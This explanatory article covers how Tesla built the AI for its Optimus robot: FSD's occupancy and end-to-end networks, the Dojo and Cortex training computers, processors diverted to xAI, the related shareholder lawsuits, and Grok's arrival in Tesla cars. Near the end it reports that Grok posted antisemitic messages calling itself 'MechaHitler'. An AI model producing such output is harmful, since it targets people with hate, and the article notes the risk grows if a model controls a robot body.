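# Tesla Optimus and its AI: Full Self-Driving networks, training computers and xAI's Grok

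## 2021 to 2023: one vision system for the car and the robot

Optimus is a humanoid robot that Tesla, the American electric-car maker, announced in August 2021 as the Tesla Bot. According to Tesla, it runs on the same kind of neural networks as Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's camera-based software that steers, brakes and accelerates its cars. Despite its name, FSD has never made a car fully self-driving. In autumn 2022, when Tesla showed its first Optimus prototypes, about 160,000 cars had the test version of FSD, and their drivers had to be ready to intervene at all times (Krisher and O'Brien, *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd*, Associated Press, 2022).

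Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, founded the AI company xAI in 2023. xAI makes the Grok language models and has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. In these first years, any intelligence Tesla claimed for Optimus came from its cars, and Grok had no part in the robot.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. Processors in a data centre run the network on recorded examples, measure the errors in its outputs, and adjust the weights repeatedly. Inference means running the trained network on new input. Tesla's cars run inference on a small onboard computer, whose speed the Tesla engineer Ashok Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* put at 144 trillion operations a second. Dojo, Tesla's supercomputer project, was for training. So when Musk says that the robot has the car's computer in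 it, he means this onboard computer.

Each car in Elluswamy's account had eight cameras, and the driving software used no radar, no lidar (ranging by laser) and no detailed prebuilt maps. In *Tesla AI Day 2021*, a three-hour presentation meant to recruit engineers, Musk, Karpathy, Elluswamy and colleagues (2021) defended the choice by analogy with people, who drive by eye. A camera image contains no distances, so the network has to infer them. Tesla thinks it has an advantage because it can collect and label clips from its customers' cars. When it dropped radar that year, engineers looked for situations where the camera networks failed, such as driving behind a truck shedding snow, and asked the fleet for similar clips. Software then labelled 10,000 of them in a week, and the team repeated this for 200 conditions. Critics have long objected that cameras alone are not enough for safe driving.

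### August 2021: the car as a robot

Musk presented the robot at the end of the event, with a person in a robot suit on stage. He argued that Tesla's cars were already "semi-sentient robots on wheels" and that it made sense to put the same technology into a human shape. The company had the inference computer, the networks and, soon, Dojo, and it knew about batteries, sensors and motors. The robot would have eight cameras and the FSD computer, and would use "all of the same tools that we use in the car". It should be able to follow a spoken request to pick up a bolt and attach it to a car with a wrench. Musk admitted that "this robot doesn't work" and said he expected a prototype the next year.

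In 2021 Tesla's cars used neural networks mostly for vision. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team, described a network that turned eight camera streams into what Tesla called vector space, a three-dimensional description of lanes, kerbs, signs and other vehicles. A separate planner, much of it hand-written C++ code, then worked out where to drive. Musk said he was sure a system divided this way could become much safer than a human driver. Karpathy expected more and more of the system to move into networks, with end-to-end training as the guiding principle, but Tesla had not got there. Rules about lanes and right of way are of little use to a machine on a factory floor, so in practice "the same networks" meant the vision networks.

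### The occupancy network

The part of the car's vision system that went into Optimus was the occupancy network, which Elluswamy presented at a computer-vision conference in June 2022. It addresses a weakness of networks that look for known kinds of object, which may miss an overturned truck or a flying trash bin if it matches none of the categories in their training data. Musk had stated the principle a year earlier: "You should not need to recognize it in order to not hit it."

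Tesla had first tried simpler methods. One marked every pixel in the image as drivable or not, but near the horizon a few pixels cover a large stretch of road, so a small error there throws off the whole map. Another estimated a distance for each pixel, but distant walls came out wavy. Both methods work in the flat image and convert to three dimensions afterwards, while the occupancy network produces its output in three dimensions directly, roughly as follows.

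1. Software corrects the eight images for differences in lens and mounting between one car and the next.
2. An image network turns each picture into features, which are lists of numbers describing what each patch contains.
3. The network sets up a coarse three-dimensional grid around the car and fuses the features from all eight cameras into it. Each position in the grid has a query *q*, a vector that encodes where the position is. Each image patch *i* supplies a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. The grid position receives the sum Σ *aᵢvᵢ*, in which the weights *aᵢ* add up to one and are larger the better *q* matches *kᵢ*. A position thus draws mostly on the patches, from whichever camera, that bear on it.
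4. The network lines up this grid with grids from earlier moments in a single coordinate frame, which gives it evidence about motion.
5. Further layers refine the coarse grid into small cells, or voxels. For each voxel the network outputs a probability that something fills it, and also a velocity, which Tesla calls occupancy flow.

The planner needs both the occupied voxels and their velocities. A car ahead on the highway fills a block of voxels, and the velocities let the planner work out that the space will be empty by the time the Tesla arrives, so it doesn't brake as it would for a wall. The grid also shows which parts of a crossing road are hidden behind a tree or a parked van, so the planner can have the car creep forward until the cameras can see them. All this takes about 10 milliseconds, faster than the cameras deliver images.

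Elluswamy's best example is a pickup truck that looked like a fence. While it moved, the older object network labelled it a truck. After it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes, the network no longer classified it as a moving object. At that time the occupancy network was supposed to cover only static things such as walls and trees, so both systems could have missed the truck. Tesla therefore put moving and static objects in one grid, which is sensible for a car because it has to avoid both.

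In September 2022, the planner that used the grid was still a hybrid of search and neural networks. 42HOW's *2022 AI Day* (2022) describes a left turn across traffic in which more than 20 road users produced over 100 combinations of paths. Calculating them all the old way could take more than a second, and Tesla allowed 50 milliseconds. The software therefore searched the promising options first, using a small network trained partly on human driving to propose paths quickly. It then scored the candidates for collisions, comfort and resemblance to what a person would do.

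### September 2022: what the robot got

Tesla showed two robots at its second AI Day, on 30 September 2022. The first, a rough development robot with exposed wires, walked on stage without a tether, turned and waved. The second used Tesla's own motors but could not walk yet, so three men carried it on stage. Tesla showed work tasks only on video, in which a robot carried a box, watered a plant and moved a metal bar at a factory workstation.

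Milan Kovac, an engineering director on Tesla's driver-assistance software, said that most of its components had ported easily: "we're just moving from a robot on wheels to a robot on legs". The robot had the car's computer and the same occupancy network, according to Robotics 24/7's *Tesla Shares More Details About Optimus Humanoid Robot* (2022), but Tesla had to train that network on different data, since an office has no lane lines. 42HOW adds that the robot's vision had to be trained on its new surroundings and needed more accurate depth and volume, because a robot handles objects that a car only avoids. The robot also had to find its way to a charging station without GPS. Tesla trained networks to pick out distinctive points in the image, and software tracked these from frame to frame to estimate the robot's position and path.

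Driving had not prepared Tesla's engineers for balance, hands or touch. For walking, they wrote a separate planner that laid out footsteps, turned them into heel and toe movements, and computed a whole-body motion that kept the robot balanced. It worked in simulation, but a real robot vibrates, bends and has noisy sensors, so another layer had to compare the intended and measured motion and correct the difference. Each hand had six motors and eleven degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), with cables for tendons. To teach the hands, engineers recorded people's movements by motion capture, built a library of them, and had software adjust the stored motion when, for example, a box was in a different place. Tesla's own presentation credited the human hand with tens of thousands of tactile sensors, but millions of hours of road video contain no touch data.

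Evan Ackerman questioned the transfer in IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022). He had doubted in 2021 that much of the car software would port and was now more optimistic. But the obstacle grid in Tesla's video still looked like a car's, with its emphasis on staying well away from anything solid, while a useful robot must approach objects and grasp them. Ackerman thought Tesla could probably adapt the grid, but it was unclear whether the result would be better than software written from the start for robots with arms. The videos were not enough to judge this. They included footage from the robot's sensors but did not show whether it acted autonomously or how many attempts each task took, and one clip stopped just before the robot put an object in a bin.

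Other specialists were harsher, mostly about the robot itself. The AI researcher Filip Piekniewski called the show "next level cringeworthy" and a scam, Krisher and O'Brien reported. Cynthia Yeung, a robotics expert, wrote that "none of this is cutting edge" and asked why Tesla wanted five fingers when warehouse robots manage with two or three. Tom Ryden, who directs the robotics incubator Mass Robotics, doubted that a human shape was the best way to make a robot affordable and useful. In *Tesla's Optimus robot isn't very impressive* (2022), Wafa Johal conceded that it might be a sign of better things to come. Animesh Garg of the University of Toronto was kinder, calling the design "a very good first step" in Nautilus's *Is Tesla's New Humanoid Robot "Optimus" an AI Gamechanger?* (2022). Even Ackerman found it astonishing that Tesla had built the robot in about eight months. None of them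 had seen evidence for Musk's larger claim, that other companies' humanoids were "missing a brain" and that Tesla's cars would supply one.

### Dojo on paper

Tesla employees said in 2022 that the company would also train the robot for its tasks on computers like those that processed the cars' video. In 2021 Tesla had just under 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most AI developers train on. A year later it had 14,000 and used 4,000 of them only to label video. Dojo was supposed to replace the GPUs. Musk said the project would count as a success if the software team wanted to switch off the GPU cluster.

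Ganesh Venkataramanan, who led Dojo, started from the common complaint that adding computing power to a training cluster is easy, but moving data between chips fast enough to keep them busy is hard. His team therefore designed the D1, a chip that connects directly to its neighbours on all sides, and packed 25 of them into a "training tile" with power coming in vertically and liquid cooling above and below. Tiles connect to each other in the same way, even across cabinet walls, without losing bandwidth.

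Tesla rated one D1 chip at 362 teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations a second, a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

| Unit | Made up of | D1 chips | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 chip | 354 small processors | 1 | 362 teraflops |
| Training tile | 25 chips | 25 | 9.05 petaflops |
| Cabinet | 12 tiles | 300 | 108.6 petaflops |
| ExaPOD | 10 cabinets | 3,000 | 1.09 exaflops |

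Venkataramanan's rounded figures on stage agree with this: nine petaflops for a tile, 100 petaflops for a cabinet, and one exaflop and more than a million small processors for the whole system. The speeds are peak rates for the short number formats common in training, so they are not comparable to the exaflops in the usual supercomputer rankings, which are measured with much longer numbers.

In August 2021 Tesla had one working tile, which had run a small language model on a test bench the week before. An audience member pointed out a difficulty with the design. Each small processor has only 1.25 megabytes of fast memory, and Dojo would reach its speed only if most of the data a processor needed was close by. Venkataramanan said Tesla had not solved this yet, but he was confident that it would.

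Musk had promised that Dojo would be operational in 2022. By that autumn, the first ExaPOD was due in early 2023 and six more were planned, according to Tesla North's *Tesla AI Day 2022* (2022). Tesla had also compared Dojo with GPUs on one operation, which took 5 microseconds on a Dojo tile and 150 on 24 GPUs. Dojo was thirty times faster, but Tesla chose the task, and the result does not show how the two would compare on a full training run. In mid-2023 Tesla nevertheless set a target of 100 exaflops of training capacity by late 2024. If built entirely from Dojo hardware, that would require about 92 ExaPODs, or some 276,000 chips. Tesla ended the Dojo project in August 2025.

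### FSD version 12

In August 2023 Musk streamed a drive with a test build of FSD version 12, which customers began to receive early the next year. On city streets, version 12 replaced the hybrid planner, more than 300,000 lines of C++ by Tesla's count, with an end-to-end network, trained as a single piece from camera input to control output. This reversed Musk's 2021 position that hand-written planning would be enough. Elluswamy (2025) later explained in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that human preferences, such as how far to swing into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, are too hard to write down as rules.

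The switch changed what "the same AI" could mean for Optimus. In 2022 Tesla could say that the robot shared the car's vision system, while engineers built its walking and grasping separately. After version 12 it could say that the robot would learn to act in the same way as the car, by training one network on video and the actions that went with it. This bigger claim makes the shortage of data more serious. A driving network outputs little more than steering and acceleration, and every customer who drives a Tesla by hand supplies correct examples of both for free. The 2022 Optimus had 40 motors, 28 in its body and six in each hand, and nobody was producing examples for those in the course of everyday life.

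## 2024 to August 2025: Nvidia clusters, chips sent to xAI and the end of Dojo

Training a single network on huge amounts of video takes a lot of computing power, and by January 2024 Musk was no longer counting on Dojo to supply it. On Tesla's earnings call that month, an analyst pointed out that the quarterly release did not mention Dojo. Musk answered that Tesla was "hedging our bets" with large orders of Nvidia GPUs, according to Insider Monkey's *Tesla, Inc. (NASDAQ:TSLA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. CleanTechnica (2024) reported that he called Dojo "a long shot worth taking" because the payoff could be very high. He said Dojo was already running training jobs and Tesla planned versions 1.5, 2 and 3.

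Musk also said Tesla needed so much training because he thinks it makes networks more efficient at inference. He compared this to driving, which takes all of a learner's concentration but only a little of an experienced driver's. If he is right, money spent in the data centre lets Tesla do more with the small computer in each car or robot.

Later that week New York's governor announced a $500 million Dojo installation at Tesla's Buffalo factory. Musk replied on X, his social network, that the money would buy a system of only about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia processors that most AI companies then wanted. He wrote that competing in AI cost at least several billion dollars a year.

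### The 25% demand

On 15 January, shortly before the call, Musk had posted that he was "uncomfortable growing Tesla to be a leader in AI & robotics" without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products outside Tesla. He held about 13% at the time, having sold a lot of Tesla stock to pay for Twitter, which he renamed X. He argued that a quarter of the votes would give him influence but still let the other shareholders overrule him. The Sherbrooke Record quoted him as saying that 15% or less would make "a takeover by dubious interests" too easy.

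Under American company law, a chief executive owes his company a duty of loyalty and may not keep for himself a business opportunity that belongs to it. Tesla had presented AI and robots to investors as its business since 2021. Governance experts told BusinessLIVE (2024) that Musk's warning could breach his duties as chief executive.

Unlike most executives, Musk could carry out such a threat, because he had founded xAI the year before and it needed the same kinds of engineers and processors as Tesla. If shareholders refused him the votes, the AI work might go to xAI, in which Tesla owned no shares until 2026. Investors who valued Tesla mainly for its future robots had the most to lose.

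Two weeks after the post, the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down Musk's 2018 pay package, which would have raised his stake to about a fifth. He was still making this argument on a call in July 2025, when he said that he did not want to be "easily ousted by activist shareholders" (Fortune, 2025). He conceded on the same call that Tesla should be able to fire him if he went "crazy".

### Cortex

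In April 2024 Musk said that Tesla would increase its active H100s from 35,000 to 85,000 by the end of the year, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk ordered Nvidia to ship thousands of AI chips* (2024), a repost of a CNBC report. The increase of 50,000 matches the size of Cortex, the cluster that Tesla then built in an extension of its Texas factory. Tesla's third-quarter update reported 29,000 H100s in operation there, and its *Q4 and FY 2024 Update* reported the cluster complete at about 50,000. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) of July 2025 reported that the company had added 16,000 H200s, for a total of 67,000 "H100 equivalents". The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed, and Tesla evidently counted the two as roughly equal.

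Nvidia rates an H100 at about 989 teraflops for 16-bit numbers, and Tesla's 362 teraflops for the D1 chip is for numbers of the same length. The peak rate of 50,000 H100s is therefore

50,000 × 989 teraflops ≈ 49.5 exaflops,

while an ExaPOD, the ten-cabinet Dojo system, was to reach 1.09 exaflops. Cortex at the end of 2024 was worth about 45 of them.

| Tesla's update for | Processors in Cortex | Peak rate | Same rate in ExaPODs |
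|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 29,000 | 28.7 exaflops | 26 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | about 50,000 | 49.5 exaflops | 45 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 67,000 equivalents | 66.3 exaflops | 61 |

Peak rates may understate Dojo's performance, because its main selling point was fast connections between chips. But in July 2024 Musk himself expected Dojo to provide the equivalent of only about 8,000 H100s by the end of the year, which he called "not massive, but not trivial either". Going by peak rates, that is about seven ExaPODs, the number Tesla had planned in 2022.

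It is less clear how much Cortex did for Optimus. In August 2024 Musk said that the cluster would train both FSD and Optimus on video. In its fourth-quarter update, Tesla said Cortex had helped produce version 13 of FSD, which used 4.2 times as much data and higher-resolution video, and halved the delay between light reaching a camera and the car responding. The same paragraph reports a new hand for Optimus, more robust walking and training on additional tasks, but does not connect these with Cortex. On the January 2025 earnings call Musk forecast that the robot's training needs would be "probably at least ultimately 10x" the car's, according to Platform Aeronaut's *TSLA 4Q24 transcript*. Tesla did not publish how it divided the processors between car and robot.

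### Processors reserved for Tesla

On 4 June 2024 CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia correspondence, that Musk had told Nvidia to send processors reserved for Tesla to X and xAI instead. Quartz's *Elon Musk told Nvidia to send AI chips for Tesla* quotes a December 2023 memo that describes Musk "prioritizing X H100 GPU cluster deployment at X versus Tesla" by redirecting 12,000 H100s. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June. Tesla therefore had to wait months for more than $500 million worth of processors. By the same arithmetic as before, the 12,000 H100s had the peak rate of about eleven ExaPODs.

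CNBC also found that an Nvidia employee wrote in April that Musk's statements to Tesla's investors about the company's purchases conflicted with the actual bookings.

Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the processors on and that they would have sat in a warehouse. He added that the extension in Texas was "almost complete" and would house 50,000 H100s for FSD.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Tesla did not finish Cortex until late 2024, so the extension could not have taken a delivery in December 2023. But by April 2024 Tesla was running 35,000 H100s elsewhere, and Musk did not explain why none of those sites had room for more. Even if they were all full, Musk decided how fast Tesla built data centres, and he had a personal interest in the company that got the chips instead. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the CNBC report in a letter to Tesla's board about his conflicts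 of interest. On the next earnings call, in July, Musk said he was worried about getting a steady supply of Nvidia processors for Tesla, and gave this as a reason to "double down on Dojo".

### The Delaware suit over xAI

On 13 June 2024, nine days after CNBC's report, the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual shareholders, Daniel Hazen and Michael Giampietro, sued Musk and Tesla's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. It was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

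The investors alleged that Musk had breached his fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to Tesla by founding and running xAI. They said he had also hired Tesla's staff for xAI, diverted processors to xAI and X, and let xAI use Tesla's data without paying. At least 11 employees had gone from Tesla to xAI, according to National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*. The investors accused the directors of letting this happen. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024), they called it "preposterous" that a chief executive could found a competitor and divert talent and resources to it. Electrek (2024) also lists Musk's threat, in his January post, not to build AI at Tesla among the alleged breaches. Besides damages, the investors wanted Musk to give up his equity in xAI, Ars Technica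 (2024) reported.

Rhode Island's public pension fund had sued three days earlier. Its 250-page complaint included accusations of insider trading and the claim that xAI was a business opportunity Musk had taken from Tesla.

The defendants' main answer was that the investors had sued in the wrong state. In April 2024 Tesla had proposed moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas and requiring derivative suits to be filed there. Holders of 63% of the shares approved this on 13 June, later on the day the Cleveland fund filed. The defendants also disputed the substance of the claims. At a hearing in October 2025, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction* (2025) covered, a lawyer for the directors warned the court against becoming "a corporate nanny" that supervises every business decision. Musk and the board dismissed the claims as attempts to "nitpick"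 his behaviour when investors should be grateful for their returns. John Nicolaou, for the investors, answered that Tesla had lost billions of dollars' worth of Musk's time to X and xAI.

Vice Chancellor Bonnie David of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suits on 13 April 2026 (*In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, 2026). The investors had argued that the old Delaware bylaw should apply because it was in force when they filed. She answered that Tesla had announced the Texas rule before any of them sued, and that it took effect within days or weeks, before the defendants had appeared in court. She declined to weigh Texas law against Delaware's. Her decision was about where the case belongs, and no court has yet ruled on whether founding xAI breached Musk's duty to Tesla.

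Getting an answer may be much harder in Texas. The state now allows companies to restrict derivative suits, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) explains. In May 2025 Tesla adopted a bylaw under which only shareholders with at least 3% of the stock, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars, can bring one. The investors appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May 2026, according to *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move* (Price, 2026), and news outlets had reported no decision by early December.

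### The reported licence for xAI's models

In September 2024, three months after the suit was filed, The Wall Street Journal reported that xAI had discussed a deal with Tesla. Tesla would license xAI's models for FSD and share some of the resulting revenue with xAI, which would also help develop a voice assistant for the cars and software for Optimus. Tesla would therefore have paid Musk's private company for the sort of AI that Musk had told shareholders Tesla was building itself.

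Musk wrote on X that he had not read the article but that a summary of it was "not accurate". He said Tesla had learned a lot from talking to xAI's engineers, which had helped it get closer to unsupervised driving, but that there was "no need to license anything from xAI". The technical reason he gave was that xAI's models, which held most of human knowledge in compressed form, were gigantic and "couldn't possibly run on the Tesla vehicle inference computer".

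He was right on that narrow point. xAI had published the weights, or parameters, of Grok-1 in March 2024, and there are 314 billion of them. Even at one byte each, they need 314 gigabytes of memory, far more than a Tesla's computer has. A driving network must also produce a new output many times a second. A language model also uses most of its capacity for things a car doesn't need.

But a model too large to run in a car could still be useful to Tesla. Developers often train a small network on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, and the small one may then fit in a car. A large model can also label training video in the data centre, or answer a robot's less urgent queries over a network connection. Musk's argument rules out only copying Grok onto the car's computer, and a licence might have covered other uses. In his denial, he also admitted that xAI's engineers were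 helping Tesla with FSD, which was awkward for both sides of the lawsuit. The defence could cite that help as a benefit of having Musk at both companies, while the investors could ask what Tesla gave in return and who had set the terms.

### The end of Dojo

In July 2025 Tesla was still planning a bigger Dojo. *Tesla Q2 2025 Earnings Analysis*, by the blogger sergeycyw, reports that the second version was due in 2026 and would scale to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. But on that month's earnings call, Musk was already considering whether the third version and AI6, a future chip for cars and robots, should be basically the same chip.

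A few days later Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract, running to the end of 2033, to make chips for a customer it did not name. Musk identified the customer as Tesla. He said that Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, would make AI6 and that $16.5 billion was only the minimum.

On 7 August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Tesla was disbanding the Dojo team. About 20 of its members had recently left for DensityAI, a start-up building data-centre hardware. DensityAI's founders included Ganesh Venkataramanan, who had presented Dojo's design in 2021 and left Tesla in 2023. Peter Bannon, who had run the project after him, was also leaving, and Tesla moved the remaining engineers to other computing work. Musk confirmed the closure. He wrote that he had to shut Dojo down once it was clear that "all paths converged to AI6", because Dojo's second version was "an evolutionary dead end".

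The departures may have made the decision easier, but there was also an engineering case for it. Training and inference make different demands on a chip. A training chip has to store intermediate results and share weight changes with thousands of other chips, so it needs a lot of memory and very fast connections. An inference chip in a car or robot has to work quickly on little power. Tesla designed Dojo for training and the AI4, AI5 and AI6 line for inference, so it was paying for two sets of chip engineers and two sets of low-level software. The costs of a design are also easier to bear when it goes into millions of cars and robots than when it is used only in Tesla's own data centre.

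Musk said it made no sense to divide Tesla's resources between two quite different designs. He said AI5, AI6 and their successors would be "excellent for inference and at least pretty good for training". Tesla could put many of them on one board for training, which would cut the cost and complexity of the cabling. He suggested that such boards were arguably a third Dojo, and in 2026 he revived the name.

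"Pretty good" was a much weaker prediction than the one in 2021 that Dojo would make Tesla's engineers want to switch off their GPUs. It also concerned a chip that Samsung had not begun to make. Until production began, Tesla had to keep training the networks for its cars and its robot mainly on Nvidia's processors.

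## July 2025 to February 2026: the shared model, Grok's voice in Optimus and Tesla's stake in xAI

Milan Kovac, who had presented the first Optimus prototypes, left Tesla in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who already ran the AI software for the cars, took over the robot as well. In October he explained why Tesla builds FSD as a single network, first at a computer-vision conference and then in a long post on X. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces the post in full. He ended it by claiming that all of it transfers seamlessly to Optimus.

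### The case for one network

Most of Tesla's competitors split driving into perception, prediction and planning, build each stage separately and decide what it passes to the next. Elluswamy conceded that such a system is easier to build and debug at first, but he thinks it loses information between stages. In one of his videos some chickens want to cross the road, and in another some geese are content to stay where they are. A perception stage that reports only a bird's position and speed leaves out whether it wants to cross, which is what the planner most needs, and nobody can list every such detail in advance.

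He also had an argument about training. A gradient measures how much the network's error would change if a given weight changed slightly, and training uses gradients to decide how to adjust the weights. Suppose that vision layers with weights θ turn images into features *z*, that later layers turn *z* into controls *u*, and that *L* measures how far *u* is from what a good driver did. Then

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂z · ∂z/∂θ.

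The vision layers therefore learn whatever reduces driving errors. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as saying that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". If engineers instead fix *z* as a list of labelled objects and write the planner by hand, the middle term is usually missing, and the vision stage learns only to match the labels.

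A single network also does the same amount of computation for every frame, so engineers know how long it will take. The 2022 planner needed more time when there were more road users.

These are good reasons to expect an end-to-end network to improve with more data, but they don't show that separate stages fail. When Elluswamy wrote, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin still carried safety monitors, while Waymo, which also uses lidar and radar, had carried passengers without safety monitors for years. Elluswamy (2026) said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a keynote at the CVPR computer-vision conference, that by June 2026 Tesla had taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in Austin, Houston and Dallas.

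### Two billion inputs and two outputs

Elluswamy used a rough count to show how hard the network's task is. Suppose it sees the last 30 seconds from seven cameras, each taking 36 frames a second with 5 million pixels per frame, and divides every frame into patches of 5 × 5 pixels. Each patch is a token, the unit of input the network works with. The cameras then supply

7 × 36 × 30 × 5,000,000 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.5 billion tokens.

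He put the total at about 2 billion, including maps, audio and motion data. Thirty seconds of audio at the 48 kilohertz he cited is only 1.4 million samples, so the 2 billion is rounded up generously. In the keynote he called the figures an illustration, not the actual configuration. The network has to turn all this input into two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration. He said language models handle a million tokens or a few million and run in data centres.

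With so many inputs, a network can easily learn the wrong cause. If branches happened to be moving in the wind in the clips where drivers braked, it might learn to brake for moving branches. Tesla addresses this with varied training data. Its fleet drives the equivalent of 500 years every day, about 4.4 million hours, and software picks out the unusual moments. In one example from Elluswamy, a car ahead skids on a wet road and slides away from the Tesla's path. FSD slows down before the car hits the barrier and bounces back, whereas software that only checked for objects on a collision course would not have braked yet.

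### Inspecting the network

An end-to-end network has no planner code for engineers to check when it makes a mistake. Tesla therefore trains it to identify vehicles, traffic lights and road edges and to produce plain-language explanations, as well as to output the controls. A small version of the language model was already running in version 14 of FSD in October 2025. In one clip from the keynote, the model's reasoning is that cones have closed the road ahead and the car needs another route.

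The network also outputs a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene using Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs that software can render from any angle. The usual method can take tens of minutes and works poorly on footage from a car, because the cameras move in nearly a straight line. Tesla's network produces a reconstruction in about 220 milliseconds. If a car parks too close to another, engineers can use the reconstruction to check whether the error was in the network's estimate of the gap or in its steering.

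This is useful for debugging. Elluswamy also said in the keynote that such traces allow guarantees about rare situations, but they can't do that on their own, because nothing in the design he described forces the action to follow from the explanation. A network may describe a closed road correctly and still choose its steering for some other reason.

### The neural world simulator

Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest problem. The simplest test is to run a new network on recorded drives and compare its commands with the human driver's. But the recording cannot show what the cameras would have seen next if the network had steered half a metre further left, so the test misses small errors that add up on a real road.

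The neural world simulator fills in the missing video. A driving network, or policy π, takes the current state *s* (what the sensors report) and gives an action *a*. The simulator *W* takes the state and the action and generates the next state:

*aₜ* = π(*sₜ*), *sₜ₊₁* = W(*sₜ*, *aₜ*).

Engineers run the two in a loop. Both can learn from the same recordings, because every clip contains the state, the action and what happened next. In 2023 Elluswamy showed an early version that continued the same clip in two ways, one with a lane change and one without. The 2025 version generated all eight camera views at 24 frames a second, fast enough for a person to drive in it for more than six minutes. Tesla let visitors try driving in it at a conference in San Diego that December.

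Tesla uses the simulator to replay old failures. In one case, FSD had passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Newer software, starting from the same clip, gave the person more room. Engineers can also make a nearby car cut in, or train the policy in the simulator by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and gets rewards for good results. But the simulator learned from the same fleet, so where recordings are scarce, as with serious crashes, its video may look realistic and still get the physics wrong, and a policy that trains on it will learn the error.

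### What carries over to Optimus

Elluswamy's claims about the robot are narrower than "the same AI" suggests.

| Part of the car's system | What Elluswamy claimed for Optimus |
|---|---|
| Method | One network from sensors to actions suits both; in 2026, "a lot" of the driving work transfers |
| World simulator | The same video-generation model also works for Optimus in a factory |
| Chip | Nothing specific in 2025 or 2026; Tesla put the car's computer in its 2022 prototype |
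| Driving data | No claim that road video teaches the robot its movements |
| Trained weights | In 2023, some shared vision networks; no such claim for the end-to-end driving network |

The 2023 claim comes from Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote*, where he called the occupancy network and a few others "all shared between the car and the robot". He said engineers could choose different voxel sizes for each. For the simulator, he showed generated video of Optimus walking through a factory and turning left or right on command. He did not say whether one set of weights generates both roads and factories or Tesla trained the same design twice.

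### Teaching the hands

Tesla had to produce training data for the robot itself. In 2024 it advertised for workers to wear motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets for hours at a time. Some of them controlled robots remotely. Teleoperation gives the cleanest examples because it records the robot's camera images together with the joint commands that completed the task. But each hour of data takes an hour of a worker's time and occupies a robot.

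In May 2025 Kovac announced that Optimus could now learn much of a task from first-person video of people, and that Tesla eventually wanted to use videos from the internet. In August, Business Insider reported that Tesla had told staff it would rely mainly on cameras. Workers now wore a rig of five cameras while doing everyday tasks. This is much cheaper, but a video of a person contains no commands for a robot's motors, so software has to work out how a differently built arm could make the same movement.

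Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, thinks this approach will fail. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, he argued that skilled hands depend on touch, which video does not record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kinds. He cited experiments in which people with numbed fingertips took several times as long to light a match, although they could still see. He also argued that the successes in speech, images and language required more than large data sets, because engineers in each field already knew how to capture and prepare the right signal, and that nobody has such a tradition for touch.

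Elluswamy's case for FSD does not rebut Brooks's argument about touch, because a car can decide where to steer almost entirely by sight. Tesla could reply that Optimus has sensors in its fingers and might learn to use them by trial and error, once it has learned the rough movement from video. That may work, but the hardest part of the training would then not come from video, and the advantage Tesla claims from its cars would shrink. Brooks's argument has less force for walking around a factory, which is what the simulator clips mostly showed. The hands were also Tesla's bottleneck in production. Fortune, citing The Information, reported that Tesla had a stock of nearly complete robots without hands or forearms, and that robots in its battery workshops were less than half as efficient as people.

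Teleoperation also made demonstrations hard to judge. In December 2025, at the Autonomy Visualized event in Miami, an Optimus raised its hands to its head, as if taking off a headset, and fell over backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the fall led some to question how autonomous the robot was. A remote operator removing a headset without disconnecting first would probably cause the same gesture, but Tesla did not confirm that this happened.

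### Grok as a voice

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted many of the posts and promised to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. The next day, at the launch of Grok 4, Musk repeated that he planned to put Grok into Optimus. In *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, Hetzner (2025) pointed out that such failures could become riskier once the model had a body. The added risk depends on whether Grok only supplies the robot's speech or also chooses its actions, in which case it could injure someone.

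Tesla first added Grok to its cars, where FSD did the driving. According to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk’s latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot*, new Teslas had Grok from 12 July 2025, and it could answer questions but could not even operate the windows or air conditioning.

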